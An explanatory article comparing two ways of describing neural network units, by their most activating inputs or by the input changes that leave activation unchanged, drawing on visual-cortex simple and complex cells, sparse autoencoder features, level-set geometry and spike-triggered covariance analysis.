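# Describing neural network features by their invariances instead of their preferred inputs

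## Two ways to describe what a unit responds to

A neural network, in a brain or a computer, consists of many simple, connected units. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, each unit has some level of activity. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers usually describe what a unit's activity stands for by giving the input that produces the most activity. They can instead give the changes to the input that leave the activity the same. These two descriptions can differ greatly, and the standard example is a pair of cell types in the visual cortex that neuroscientists have studied since the 1960s.

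### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A *unit* is anything that has a single activation value for each input. A biological neuron is a unit whose activation is its firing rate or something that tracks it, such as the calcium level inside the cell. An artificial neuron is also a unit. Its activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, passed through a simple function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Image networks repeat the same neuron at every position. The full set of copies is a channel, which can also serve as a unit, with the average over positions as its activation.

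Individual artificial neurons are often hard to describe at all. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, and so spread each property over a combination of neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat this as a hypothesis for large language models.

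Much work has therefore moved from neurons to *features*. A feature is a direction or component inside a network that researchers treat as representing one property of the input. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer for the input $x$, and $\phi$ is a direction in the space of such lists, then the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ is one number per input, so the feature is also a unit. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of a concept and changing the activation changes the model's behaviour to match.

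In language models the usual source of features is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sparse combination of learned features. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is its activation and $b$ is a constant offset. Training pushes toward an accurate reconstruction of $h$ and also toward a small total of feature activations, so most of the $f_i$ are exactly zero on any one token (a word or piece of a word). They applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and examined one set of 4,096 features closely. One of those features is active on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

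### Describing a unit by its peak

A unit's *preferred input* is the input that activates it most, which neuroscientists call the most exciting input. Researchers can start from random noise and change it step by step to increase the unit's activation (activation maximization), or run a large dataset through the network and keep the *top-activating examples*.

For language models the second route is standard and largely automatic, which matters because nobody could label millions of features by hand. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. It records a feature's activations over a large dataset, picks mostly the examples with the highest values, and gives them to another language model, which writes a short description. In a close counterpart from neuroscience, *Letting the neural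 code speak* (2026) screened 1.2 million photographs for each of a set of monkey neurons. It used a digital twin, a network that predicts the recorded neurons' responses to arbitrary images, instead of showing every photograph to the monkey. It kept the least activating images as well as the most activating ones, because many visual neurons fire at a raised baseline and particular features suppress them, which a preferred input does not show.

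### Simple and complex cells

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is an early stage of visual processing in the mammalian brain. Many of its neurons respond to a Gabor patch, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at the edges. Each patch has an orientation, a spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) and a phase (where the light and dark stripes fall within the patch). Shifting the stripes sideways by half a cycle swaps the light and dark stripes.

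*Simple cells* respond only when orientation, frequency and phase all match, while *complex cells* require the right orientation and frequency but respond at any phase. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used these two cell types to argue that a preferred input is a poor summary of a unit.

A simple cell is roughly one striped filter followed by a threshold. Give it a patch with the best orientation and frequency, but with its phase off by an angle $\theta$, and the activation is $A\cos\theta$ where that is positive and zero otherwise. At 60° the response has dropped by half; at 90° it is gone. The "energy model" of a complex cell has two such filters, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds their squares. The same patch now gives

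$$(A\cos\theta)^2 + (A\sin\theta)^2 = A^2 ,$$

and the phase has dropped out altogether.

A search for the preferred input of each returns a single striped patch, and the two patches may be identical. With the exact energy model, repeated searches would find patches with different phases, which would reveal the difference. Real cells are unlikely to be so exact. In an older model, which goes back to the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, a complex cell pools several simple cells with different phases. If the pooling is slightly uneven, one phase produces the strongest response, even though the response at every other phase is at least 80% of the maximum. When Cadena and colleagues optimized six images for a cell of this kind, four of them were the same patch.

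Two terms describe what the single patch does not show. *Selectivity* is how much a unit's activation falls when the input departs from the unit's preferred input. An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves the activation the same or nearly the same. The simple cell is selective for phase, while the complex cell is invariant to it. Neither term is much use without the other. For example, a broken unit that always outputs zero is invariant to every change, so a list of its invariances would be uninformative.

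Actual neurons fall less neatly into two classes. Physiologists commonly sort them by showing stripes that drift steadily through all phases. A simple cell's response rises and falls as the stripes pass, while a complex cell's stays level. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* gives the usual rule, which divides the fluctuating part of the response ($F_1$) by its mean ($F_0$) and calls the cell simple if the ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below. Across neurons, the distribution of these ratios has two peaks when they are computed from spikes. It has only one when they are computed from the voltage inside the cell, both in the model in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* and in experiments. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) scored 10,228 mouse neurons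 on how much their strongly activating images differ from one another, and found a continuous spread with simulated simple and complex cells at opposite ends. A cell's degree of invariance also depends on the conditions. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that complex cells become sensitive to phase when the contrast of the stripes is low.

### Three meanings of "equally activating"

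Given that last finding, phase seems not to matter to a complex cell when the cell responds strongly, and to matter more when it responds weakly. The claim that complex cells are insensitive to phase therefore needs qualification. Writers on invariance often conflate at least three claims that should be kept separate.

Some work concerns inputs that all produce a response *near the maximum*. Ding and colleagues synthesized twenty images per neuron, which they call varied exciting inputs. The images' pixels differed as much as possible, but each image had to reach at least 85% of the response to the preferred input, according to their digital twin. Cadena and colleagues set the threshold at 80% or 90%, depending on the model. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since only one input may reach the exact maximum. The concern is that such images represent very little of a neuron's normal activity.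 When Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops of natural images through their model, 0.006% of them passed the 85% threshold.

Other work concerns inputs that share a *lower activation*. The set of all inputs that give a unit the same activation is a *level set*, and a unit has one for every value it can take, most of them far from the peak. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists the measurement of "iso-response curves", which trace such sets in recorded neurons, alongside the search for preferred stimuli. A description that fits a unit's high activations may not fit its lower ones. For example, 98% of the tokens that activate Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature above 5 are Arabic, compared with 25% of the tokens that barely activate it. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, raises the same objection to a feature that Anthropic, the AI company, had named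 after the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits at very high activations, but the post notes that Anthropic's own scoring rated the bridge irrelevant to the median text where the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that large activations have larger effects on the model's output, so describing those correctly matters most. This argument is strong for a one-layer model like theirs, but they concede that it rests on conjecture for deeper models.

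The strictest sense concerns inputs that share a *whole activation vector*, meaning that every unit in a layer takes the same value, or close to it. The inputs that produce a given vector are its *preimage*. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that reconstructing inputs from activations helps to show which information a model keeps and which it discards. Inputs that agree on the whole vector agree on each unit in it, but inputs that agree on one unit can differ on others. For example, shifting the stripes under a complex cell leaves its activation unchanged while the simple cells around it change. Ding and colleagues measured something like this in mice. They took two varied exciting inputs for one neuron and tested whether the activity of the surrounding population revealed which one the mouse was seeing. The median accuracy was 80%, against 50% for guessing.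 An invariance of one unit is therefore no evidence that the network has lost the information.

### The question, and a third candidate

A description of a unit is useful if it lets someone predict the unit's activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise treats a feature description as a hypothesis, which has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples. Unseen examples provide better support, especially inputs that look as if they should activate the feature but do not. We can therefore compare a description built from the preferred input or top-activating examples with one built from the changes that leave the activation the same by testing which predicts better for a similar amount of effort.

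A fair comparison of the two descriptions has to account for the effort each takes. A complete catalogue of a unit's level sets (the sets of inputs that activate it equally), each labelled with its activation, would give the unit's response to every input and so be more informative than any single example. Nobody has such a catalogue. Researchers can get a sample of equally activating inputs, or a short list of changes that they thought to test. A set of top-activating examples can also hint at what the unit ignores, through the differences among them. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimized image for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Several images that had to differ from each other suggested fur texture instead, and the dataset examples broadly agreed; one of them was a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

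Lists of invariances have a weakness of their own, which Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, bring out with a formula. For a response $r$, a feature of interest $s$ and other features $n$, they define invariance as

$$1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)} ,$$

where $H(r\mid s)$ is the variation left in the response once $s$ is fixed, and $I(n;r\mid s)$ is the part of that variation which $n$ accounts for. For a slightly noisy complex cell, with orientation and frequency as $s$ and phase as $n$, the value is close to 1. Everything hangs on what goes into $n$. Their example is a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples, in an experiment where the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones are not. The response may only track colour, and the experimenter will not find out without varying colour separately.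 Language has its own version of the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a grammatical feature should survive a change of words, whereas a feature for a particular word need not, so the test has to fit the claim.

Preferred inputs and invariances both describe only the path from input to activation. A unit can also be described by what it causes downstream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model became more likely to write about war, an effect that neither the feature's preferred inputs nor its invariances would have revealed. The two facts together suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact suggests alone. In their experiments, descriptions from top-activating examples were usually better at predicting which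 inputs activate a feature, and descriptions from output effects were better at predicting what happens when someone amplifies it. Combining the two worked best overall.

The evidence on these descriptions comes from mathematics, recordings and experiments on artificial networks, and it does not all measure the same thing. The geometric results apply to level sets at any response strength. Recordings with random stimuli include responses of many strengths, and iso-response measurements hold a chosen response fixed, so both cover responses below the maximum. Synthesized images shown to living neurons stay near the maximum, as does the search that Cadena and colleagues ran in vision networks, while methods that reconstruct an image from a layer's activations match the whole activation vector. Experiments on the single best image test the preferred input directly. In language models, optimized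 prompts target the maximum and sampled preimages target the whole vector. Tests that change a text's wording but keep its meaning often check only whether the feature activates at all, which is a weaker requirement than any of the three senses of invariance. For a feature meant to detect harmful requests, deception or a hidden trigger, that weaker test may be the one that matters, because a detector that doesn't activate on a paraphrase has failed even if its top examples look convincing.

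## What the geometry of a unit's response allows and rules out

An image of $d$ pixels is a list of $d$ brightness values, or a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A unit's activation $f(x)$ gives each point $x$ a height, which makes a landscape over the inputs. The level set at a value $c$,

$$\Omega_c = \{x : f(x) = c\},$$

is the contour of this landscape at height $c$. The preferred input is the highest summit, and an invariance is a movement along a contour. Some of what the two kinds of description can achieve follows from this picture alone, before any experiment.

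### How large a level set is

The equation $f(x)=c$ puts one condition on the $d$ numbers in $x$, so the level set is usually a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. A small step $e$ away from $x$ changes the activation by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot e$, where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction of steepest increase. Steps at right angles to the gradient therefore leave the activation unchanged to first order. If the gradient isn't zero, there are $d-1$ dimensions of such steps, and the implicit function theorem guarantees a surface of the same dimension through $x$ on which $f$ is exactly constant. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, that surface has 9,999 dimensions.

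There are exceptions. At a maximum, the gradient is zero and the level set can shrink to a point. On a plateau, such as a whole region of inputs where the unit outputs zero, the level set can have all $d$ dimensions.

Berkes and Wiskott (2006) pointed out in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* that strict invariance is normally absent at the preferred input, where researchers look for it, because every change there lowers the response. At almost any other input, an enormous family of changes leaves the response the same, but most of them are hard to interpret. Every unit, however selective, is constant along most directions. Describing a unit as invariant to rotation at some input is therefore not very informative without specifying how much rotation and over which inputs.

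Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, combined invariance and selectivity into one score. They counted a unit as firing when its response exceeded a threshold, which they set so that the unit fired on about 1% of random inputs. Then they took inputs that activate the unit almost maximally and transformed them by a limited amount, for example by rotating them less than 15°. The score is $L/G$, where $L$ is the fraction of transformed inputs on which the unit still fires and $G$ is its firing rate on random inputs. A unit that fired on every input would score 1. Since $G$ is about 0.01, the highest possible score is about 100. On natural video, the units in their best single-layer network averaged 32, so they still fired on roughly a third of the frames within five frames of a strongly activating one.

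Distance also matters because a surface with a different activation may be very close. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) studies the boundary between two classes in an image classifier. This boundary is also a level set, because the difference between the two class scores is zero everywhere on it. For 100 correctly classified photographs, the researchers searched for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly, and in a network with ordinary training, even the fiftieth change was not noticeable to the eye. A photograph can thus have thousands of dimensions along which it can change without changing its label, and still have dozens of independent directions in which a barely visible change can give it a different label.

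### Three units

The first example is the simple cell described earlier, a *rectified linear filter* $f(x)=\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$, where $w$ has length 1. For any $c>0$, its level set is the flat surface $w\cdot x=c$, and adding a pattern $e$ with $w\cdot e=0$ does not change the response, however strong the pattern. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) gives the same argument for every unit that applies a fixed function to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Thresholds and squashing functions change the values on the level sets but never curve them. The filter $w$ determines all the level sets, and the preferred input among inputs of length $r$ is $rw$, the filter scaled to that length. If a unit is known to be of this type, its preferred input is therefore enough to determine all its level sets.

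The *energy model* of a complex cell is $f(x)=(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the level set at $c$ contains every input whose projection onto their plane lies on a circle of radius $\sqrt c$, whatever its components in the other $d-2$ dimensions. Moving around the circle shifts the phase of the stripes. A single preferred input is one point on such a circle and doesn't determine the circle's plane, so recovering the unit takes a second image. The choice of second image is partly arbitrary because many pairs of filters in the same plane define the same unit. As Berkes and Wiskott note, rotating $w_1$ and $w_2$ together within their plane gives exactly the same function.

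A *radial unit*, such as $f(x)=\exp(-\|x-\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, responds only to the distance from a centre $\mu$, so its level sets are spheres around $\mu$. The response is 80% of the maximum at a distance of $0.67\sigma$. The centre and the width $\sigma$ fully determine the response. The spheres have $d-1$ dimensions, as do the filter's flat surfaces, but the response falls equally fast in every direction away from $\mu$, so the unit has no invariance worth reporting.

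These three units can share a preferred input. Allow only inputs of length 1, set $w=w_1=\mu$ and $\sigma=1$, and turn the shared preferred input by 60° toward some other pattern. The activations, as fractions of the maximum, are:

| Unit | Level sets in the full space | Turned 60° toward $w_2$ | Turned 60° toward a pattern at right angles to $w_1$ and $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified filter | flat surfaces | 0.50 | 0.50 |
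| Energy model | circles, extended along $d-2$ dimensions | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Radial unit | spheres | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The energy model is both the most tolerant unit in the table and the least tolerant, depending on the direction.

Two units can share their invariances on one set of inputs but not on a larger one. The filter and the radial unit are an example. For inputs of length 1, $\|x-\mu\|^2=2-2\mu\cdot x$, so the radial unit's activation depends only on $\mu\cdot x$, as the filter's does. The two units therefore have the same level sets on these inputs, although their activations on each level set differ. If the length can vary, the level sets differ too. Doubling the strength of the preferred input doubles the filter's activation and reduces the radial unit's to 61% of its original value.

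A unit's preferred input determines the rest of its response only if we already know the unit's type, and only if units of that type differ by no more than one image and perhaps a number for height or width. Units in trained networks are not guaranteed to meet these conditions. In the sparse coding networks that Paiton and colleagues studied in 2020, for example, neurons in the same layer inhibit each other, which bends their level sets away from the origin. Keeping a neuron's activation constant while adding a pattern orthogonal to its own therefore requires adding more of its own pattern too. As a result, the response falls off around the neuron's pattern in directions where the response of a plain filter with the same weights would not change.

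### The shape of a peak

Near a smooth peak $x^*$ the gradient vanishes, and the second derivatives decide how fast the activation falls. Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature along direction $v_i$, meaning the second derivative with its sign reversed, where the $v_i$ are the principal axes of the peak. Then

$$f(x^*+t\,v_i)\approx f(x^*)-\tfrac12\lambda_i t^2 .$$

A drop of $\Delta$ therefore happens at the distance

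$$t_i=\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda_i}.$$

If one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, a drop of $\Delta=0.5$ puts the level set at distance 0.1 from the peak along the first and at distance 1 along the second. Over all directions, the level set forms an ellipsoid that is longest where the curvature is lowest. A smaller drop gives a smaller ellipsoid of the same shape, which shrinks to a point as the drop approaches zero. Invariance near a preferred input is therefore a matter of degree, and the ratio of the distances, here 10 to 1, is a measure of it that does not depend on $\Delta$.

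The long axis is easy to miss. Halfway between the two directions, the curvature is 50.5 and the level set lies at distance 0.14, only slightly farther than along the steep axis. Only directions within about 10° of the flat one allow a movement of 0.5 or more. Testing a few random changes to a preferred input will therefore often make the unit seem to tolerate no change. Finding the flat directions requires a search or a guess.

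The curvatures also depend on how one measures distance. If the scale along the steep axis used units a tenth as large, both curvatures would equal 1 and the ellipsoid would become a sphere. A change of scale can make any smooth peak with positive curvatures round. When researchers report that a unit is ten times more tolerant of one change than of another, the comparison depends on their distance measure, such as the total squared difference between pixels. A measure closer to human perception could give another ranking. Wang and Ponce (2022) used a perceptual distance in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* to compare how far the farthest and nearest points on a level set are from the peak it surrounds. In the quadratic approximation, the ratio of those two distances is the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

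Curvature at one peak contains no information about other peaks. If a radial unit of height 1 has a second bump of height 0.9 ten widths away, the second bump contributes less than $10^{-21}$ at the first peak, so the curvatures there are effectively those of a single bump. The true level set at 0.5 consists of two separate spheres, but the approximation based on those curvatures finds only one. The polysemantic neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model, which responds to both academic citations and Korean text, is plausibly such a case. Even a careful study of which changes to a citation leave its activation the same would not reveal its response to Korean.

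There are two ways to study the response farther from the peak. One, which Wang and Ponce take from a branch of mathematics called Morse theory, is to lower $c$ from the top and count the separate pieces of the level set. The count can change only when $c$ passes the height of a peak, a pit or a pass between peaks, so a new piece reveals a peak that the local analysis missed. Using a related method, which searches for level-set images both near a peak and from random starting points, they found that units late in a vision network have several peaks far apart, each nearly round. The other way is to move away from the peak step by step. In *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2015) hold the length of the input fixed and move away from the preferred input in steps of 18°, up to 90°, searching at each angle for the highest and lowest responses.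 For a linear filter, both responses follow the cosine of the angle, while for an ideal complex cell the highest response stays at the maximum up to 90°. Because each search starts from the result of the previous one, the method tends to follow a ridge and can miss a peak with no ridge leading to it.

### Berkes and Wiskott's method for quadratic units

For one broad class of units the local analysis needs no trial and error. A quadratic unit has the form

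$$g(x)=\tfrac12 x^\top Hx+b^\top x+k ,$$

where $b$ is an ordinary linear filter, the symmetric matrix $H$ holds a weight for every pair of pixels, and $k$ is a constant. The energy model is the case with $b=0$ and $H=2(w_1w_1^\top+w_2w_2^\top)$. Physiologists also fit such functions to the responses of recorded neurons to random stimuli.

Berkes and Wiskott first find the preferred input $x^+$ among inputs of a fixed length $r$, because many quadratic functions would otherwise grow without limit. They set $r$ to the average length of the inputs. When $r$ is small, the linear term dominates and $x^+$ looks like $b$, but when $r$ is large, $x^+$ looks like the leading eigenvector of $H$. One unit can therefore have different preferred inputs at low and high contrast.

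Next they find the directions in which the response declines least. A straight step would change the input's length, so they move along great circles, the straightest paths on a sphere. In a direction $w$ of length 1, at right angles to $x^+$, the second derivative at the peak is

$$w^\top Hw-\frac{1}{r^2}\left(x^{+\top}Hx^++b^\top x^+\right).$$

The second part is the same for every $w$, so the flattest direction is the one with the largest $w^\top Hw$. A standard eigenvector calculation finds it, then the next flattest, and so on. For the energy model, the formula gives 0 toward the second filter and −2 in every direction perpendicular to both filters. For a linear unit, it gives the same negative number in every direction, and that number comes entirely from the curvature of the sphere.

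They tried the method on 50 model units trained on small patches of moving natural images, using a rule that favours slowly changing outputs. The trained units resembled complex cells. To display an invariance, they started at $x^+$ and moved in the chosen direction until the response fell below 80% of the maximum or the angle from $x^+$ reached 90°. For one unit, the response was still 99.6% of the maximum at 90° in the direction that shifted the phase, but it fell below 80% at 55° in the direction that changed the orientation. Other units still responded strongly when the position, size or curvature of the stripes changed.

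Each unit had 49 such directions, and some would be flatter than others by chance. Berkes and Wiskott therefore generated random quadratic functions whose outputs had the same mean and variance on the same images, and collected 50,000 of their second derivatives for comparison. Of the trained units' invariances, 28% were flatter than this baseline at the 95% level, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three that were. Phase invariance always passed this test. The comparison makes a claim of invariance more informative, because being constant along most directions does not by itself set a unit apart.

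A flat direction often looks like noise when viewed as an image on its own, but adding it to the preferred input may bend the stripes in a recognizable way. Because invariances are changes to the preferred input, a description that left that input out would be hard to read. Berkes and Wiskott call the preferred input "at least incomplete" as a characterization, but also "extremely informative in practice". Their method shares the main weakness of all local analysis, which is that the formula holds only close to $x^+$. It also inherits a problem from the preferred input, since the inputs around $x^+$ may be just as unrepresentative if $x^+$ is unlike anything the unit normally receives.

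### Why a complete account is not a summary

The main argument against describing units by their invariances is that even a complete description would only give researchers what they already have. A full catalogue of level sets with their activations is just the function $f$, and researchers already have $f$ for an artificial network because they can run the network on any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make this point about whole networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observe that the weights and operations are a complete description, but nobody they know feels that it explains how the network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding needs something compact. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found anything similar for Go. A list of level sets is hopelessly far from compact, since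 ten brightness levels in each of 50 dimensions already make $10^{50}$ inputs.

Leaving out the activation values would shorten the list, but it would no longer distinguish a unit that is active only on dogs from one that is active on everything except dogs, because the two have the same level sets. Any description by invariances therefore needs to include the activation for at least one input, and the preferred input is an obvious choice.

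The argument is correct, but it counts against completeness, not invariances. A preferred input is also a summary, and a much more drastic one, so the choice is between summaries, and brevity can't settle it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Kepler's laws with a shorthand copy of the observations behind them. Both are shorter than the original records, but only the laws add to our understanding of the planets. On their account, understanding consists in a model that makes prediction possible, and compression follows because nobody needs to store separately what they can predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise doubt that a zip file improves anyone's understanding of its contents. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they distinguish how well an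 explanation fits the data it was built on from how well it succeeds on data that were not yet available, and they count simplicity in an explanation's favour.

By these standards, a few invariances can be an efficient description of a unit. A general quadratic unit on patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 33,153 coefficients, while its preferred input and three flattest directions are four images, or 1,024 numbers. For an exact energy model, two images and the rule for combining them are enough to predict the response to every input, which no single image can do.

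A summary has to succeed on new inputs, which should come from a stated range and include some where the activation is low. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, and so leaves out an invariance. "Animal" is too broad because it claims an invariance the neuron lacks, but it would score perfectly if checked only on the strongly activating pictures, which all show animals. Only five of the 18 scoring methods tested in the paper reliably penalized both errors.

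Taken literally, a preferred input predicts a unit's activation at only one point. People generalize from it by assuming that the activation falls as inputs look less similar, and they judge similarity by eye. Invariances are most useful where this assumption fails, because they identify inputs that look quite different but activate the unit equally. The steep directions lead to inputs that look almost the same but don't activate it. A summary that includes both is easier to test than a single picture because it makes more predictions that could be wrong.

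Such a summary may still be impossible to put into words. Wang and Ponce found a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex with one contour that ran almost exactly round the colour wheel, so "any hue" described it well. More often they found no simple label for the change along a contour, and they suspect that named changes, such as rotation, are a small fraction of those that leave a unit's activation the same. A preferred input doesn't have to be put into words because it can be shown. The nearest equivalent for an unnamed invariance is a sequence of images, which is how Berkes and Wiskott presented theirs.

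## Random stimuli and equal-response measurements in recorded neurons

Berkes and Wiskott could calculate the flat directions of a quadratic unit because they had its formula. Experimenters have no formula for a neuron in a living animal, and they have perhaps an hour to show it stimuli and record its spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. They can show it many thousands of random stimuli and then work out what those that preceded spikes had in common. Or they can choose a response in advance and keep adjusting the stimulus until the neuron produces it.

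### The average stimulus before a spike

In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues explain the first approach with simulated neurons. Their stimulus is a row of eight bars, each of which takes a new random brightness on every frame. If the chance of a spike depends on the last six frames, each stimulus is a list of 48 numbers, or a point in 48 dimensions. In the underlying model, a few linear filters act on the stimulus, some function combines their outputs into a firing rate, and the neuron spikes at random at that rate.

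The *spike-triggered average* (STA) takes little work. The experimenter collects the stimulus that preceded each spike and averages the collection. Suppose that the numbers in the stimulus are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a simple cell has the firing rate $\max(0,x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the output of its filter. Stimuli with a high rate precede more spikes, so each stimulus counts in proportion to its rate:

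$$\text{STA}_1=\frac{E[x_1\max(0,x_1)]}{E[\max(0,x_1)]}=\frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.25 .$$

The average is zero in every other direction, so the STA points along the cell's filter, which for this cell is also the direction of the preferred input.

For a complex cell that follows the energy model, with the rate $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the spike-triggered average (STA) is zero, because any stimulus and its negative, with light and dark swapped, are equally likely to cause a spike and so cancel in the average. A search for the preferred input would still find a striped patch.

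### Comparing the variances

The *spike-triggered covariance* (STC) recovers what the average loses. It is the covariance matrix of the $N$ collected stimuli $s_n$,

$$C=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}(s_n-\text{STA})(s_n-\text{STA})^\top ,$$

and the variance of the collection along any direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top C u$. Over all the stimuli shown, this variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the directions in which the stimuli before spikes differ most from the rest.

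In the energy model, the variance along the first filter is

$$\frac{E[x_1^2(x_1^2+x_2^2)]}{E[x_1^2+x_2^2]}=\frac{3+1}{2}=2 ,$$

and it is also 2 along the second filter and along every mixture of the two. In the other 46 directions it stays at 1. The same calculation works for the simple cell and for a radial unit whose width $\sigma$ is 1:

| Unit | STA | Variance along the unit's filters | Variance in other directions |
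|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified filter, $\max(0,x_1)$ | 1.25 along $x_1$ | 0.43 | 1 |
| Energy model, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Radial unit with centre $\mu$ | $\mu/2$ | (no separate filters) | 0.5 |

A raised variance along a direction means that spikes tend to follow stimuli with a large component in that direction, positive or negative. A lowered variance means that the stimuli that precede spikes cover a narrower range than the full set, usually because a large component of either sign suppresses spiking. A rectified filter, however, lowers the variance along the direction that excites it, because only one half of the range produces spikes. Schwartz and colleagues avoid confusing this with suppression by removing the STA from all the stimuli before they compute the covariance. The radial unit lowers the variance equally in every direction.

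If neither the mean nor the variance changes along a direction, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the direction doesn't affect the cell. For example, the rate could be the product $x_1x_2x_3$ plus a constant large enough to keep it positive in practice. All three directions would then affect the cell, but neither the mean nor the covariance would change.

With a limited number of spikes, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 by chance, so the experimenter has to test whether a deviation is real. The experimenter shifts the spike train in time relative to the stimuli, which destroys the connection between them, and computes the eigenvalues again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of largest and smallest eigenvalues that chance produces. If a real eigenvalue lies outside this range, its direction counts as relevant, and the experimenter repeats the test in the remaining dimensions.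 In the simulated complex cell of Schwartz and colleagues, 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes were enough for two eigenvalues to differ clearly from the rest. The error in a filter's direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes per stimulus dimension, so halving it takes a recording four times as long.

### From the relevant directions to the contours

The relevant directions give one part of the level set immediately. If only two of 48 directions matter, every level set extends without limit along the other 46. Its shape within the two relevant directions comes from a comparison of frequencies. By Bayes' rule,

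$$\text{rate}(s)\;\propto\;\frac{p(s\mid\text{spike})}{p(s)} .$$

The experimenter divides the plane of the two filters into small bins and counts how many stimuli fell into each bin and how many of those preceded a spike. The fraction that preceded a spike is the firing rate in that bin, and lines of equal firing rate are slices through the level sets. For the energy model, the density of stimuli that preceded a spike divided by the density of all stimuli is $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, so the lines are circles. Because the counts include weak responses as well as strong ones, they give contours at many response levels, which a set of near-maximal images cannot provide.

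Schwartz and colleagues also simulated a cell with one excitatory filter and two suppressive filters that divide the response. Along its equal-response contours, stimuli with a stronger suppressive component also have a stronger excitatory component to offset it. The cell's preferred input would not reveal this relationship, because it has no component along the suppressive filters.

Counting in bins works for one or two filters. With more filters, the number of bins grows exponentially and most stay empty, so the experimenter has to assume something about the shape of the response function. The individual filters are also partly arbitrary, as they are for quadratic units.

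### Complex cells in cats and monkeys

Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) applied the method to complex cells in the primary visual cortex of cats, using random bars at each cell's preferred orientation. Most of the cells had two significant eigenvectors, according to Carandini's (2005) review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* Each eigenvector looked like the receptive field of a simple cell, and the two had similar spatial frequencies and phases about 90° apart. The firing rate rose with the strength of either pattern or its negative, as it does for the pair of filters in the energy model. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports that when natural images replaced the bars, 17 of 26 cat complex cells also had such a pair, while the others had only one significant filter.

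Carandini cautions that this kind of analysis is especially likely to find energy models, because covariance is a quadratic measure and the energy model is a quadratic unit. Somewhat reassuringly, artificial networks trained to reproduce complex cells' responses tended to develop similar connections, even though they had no built-in bias toward squaring.

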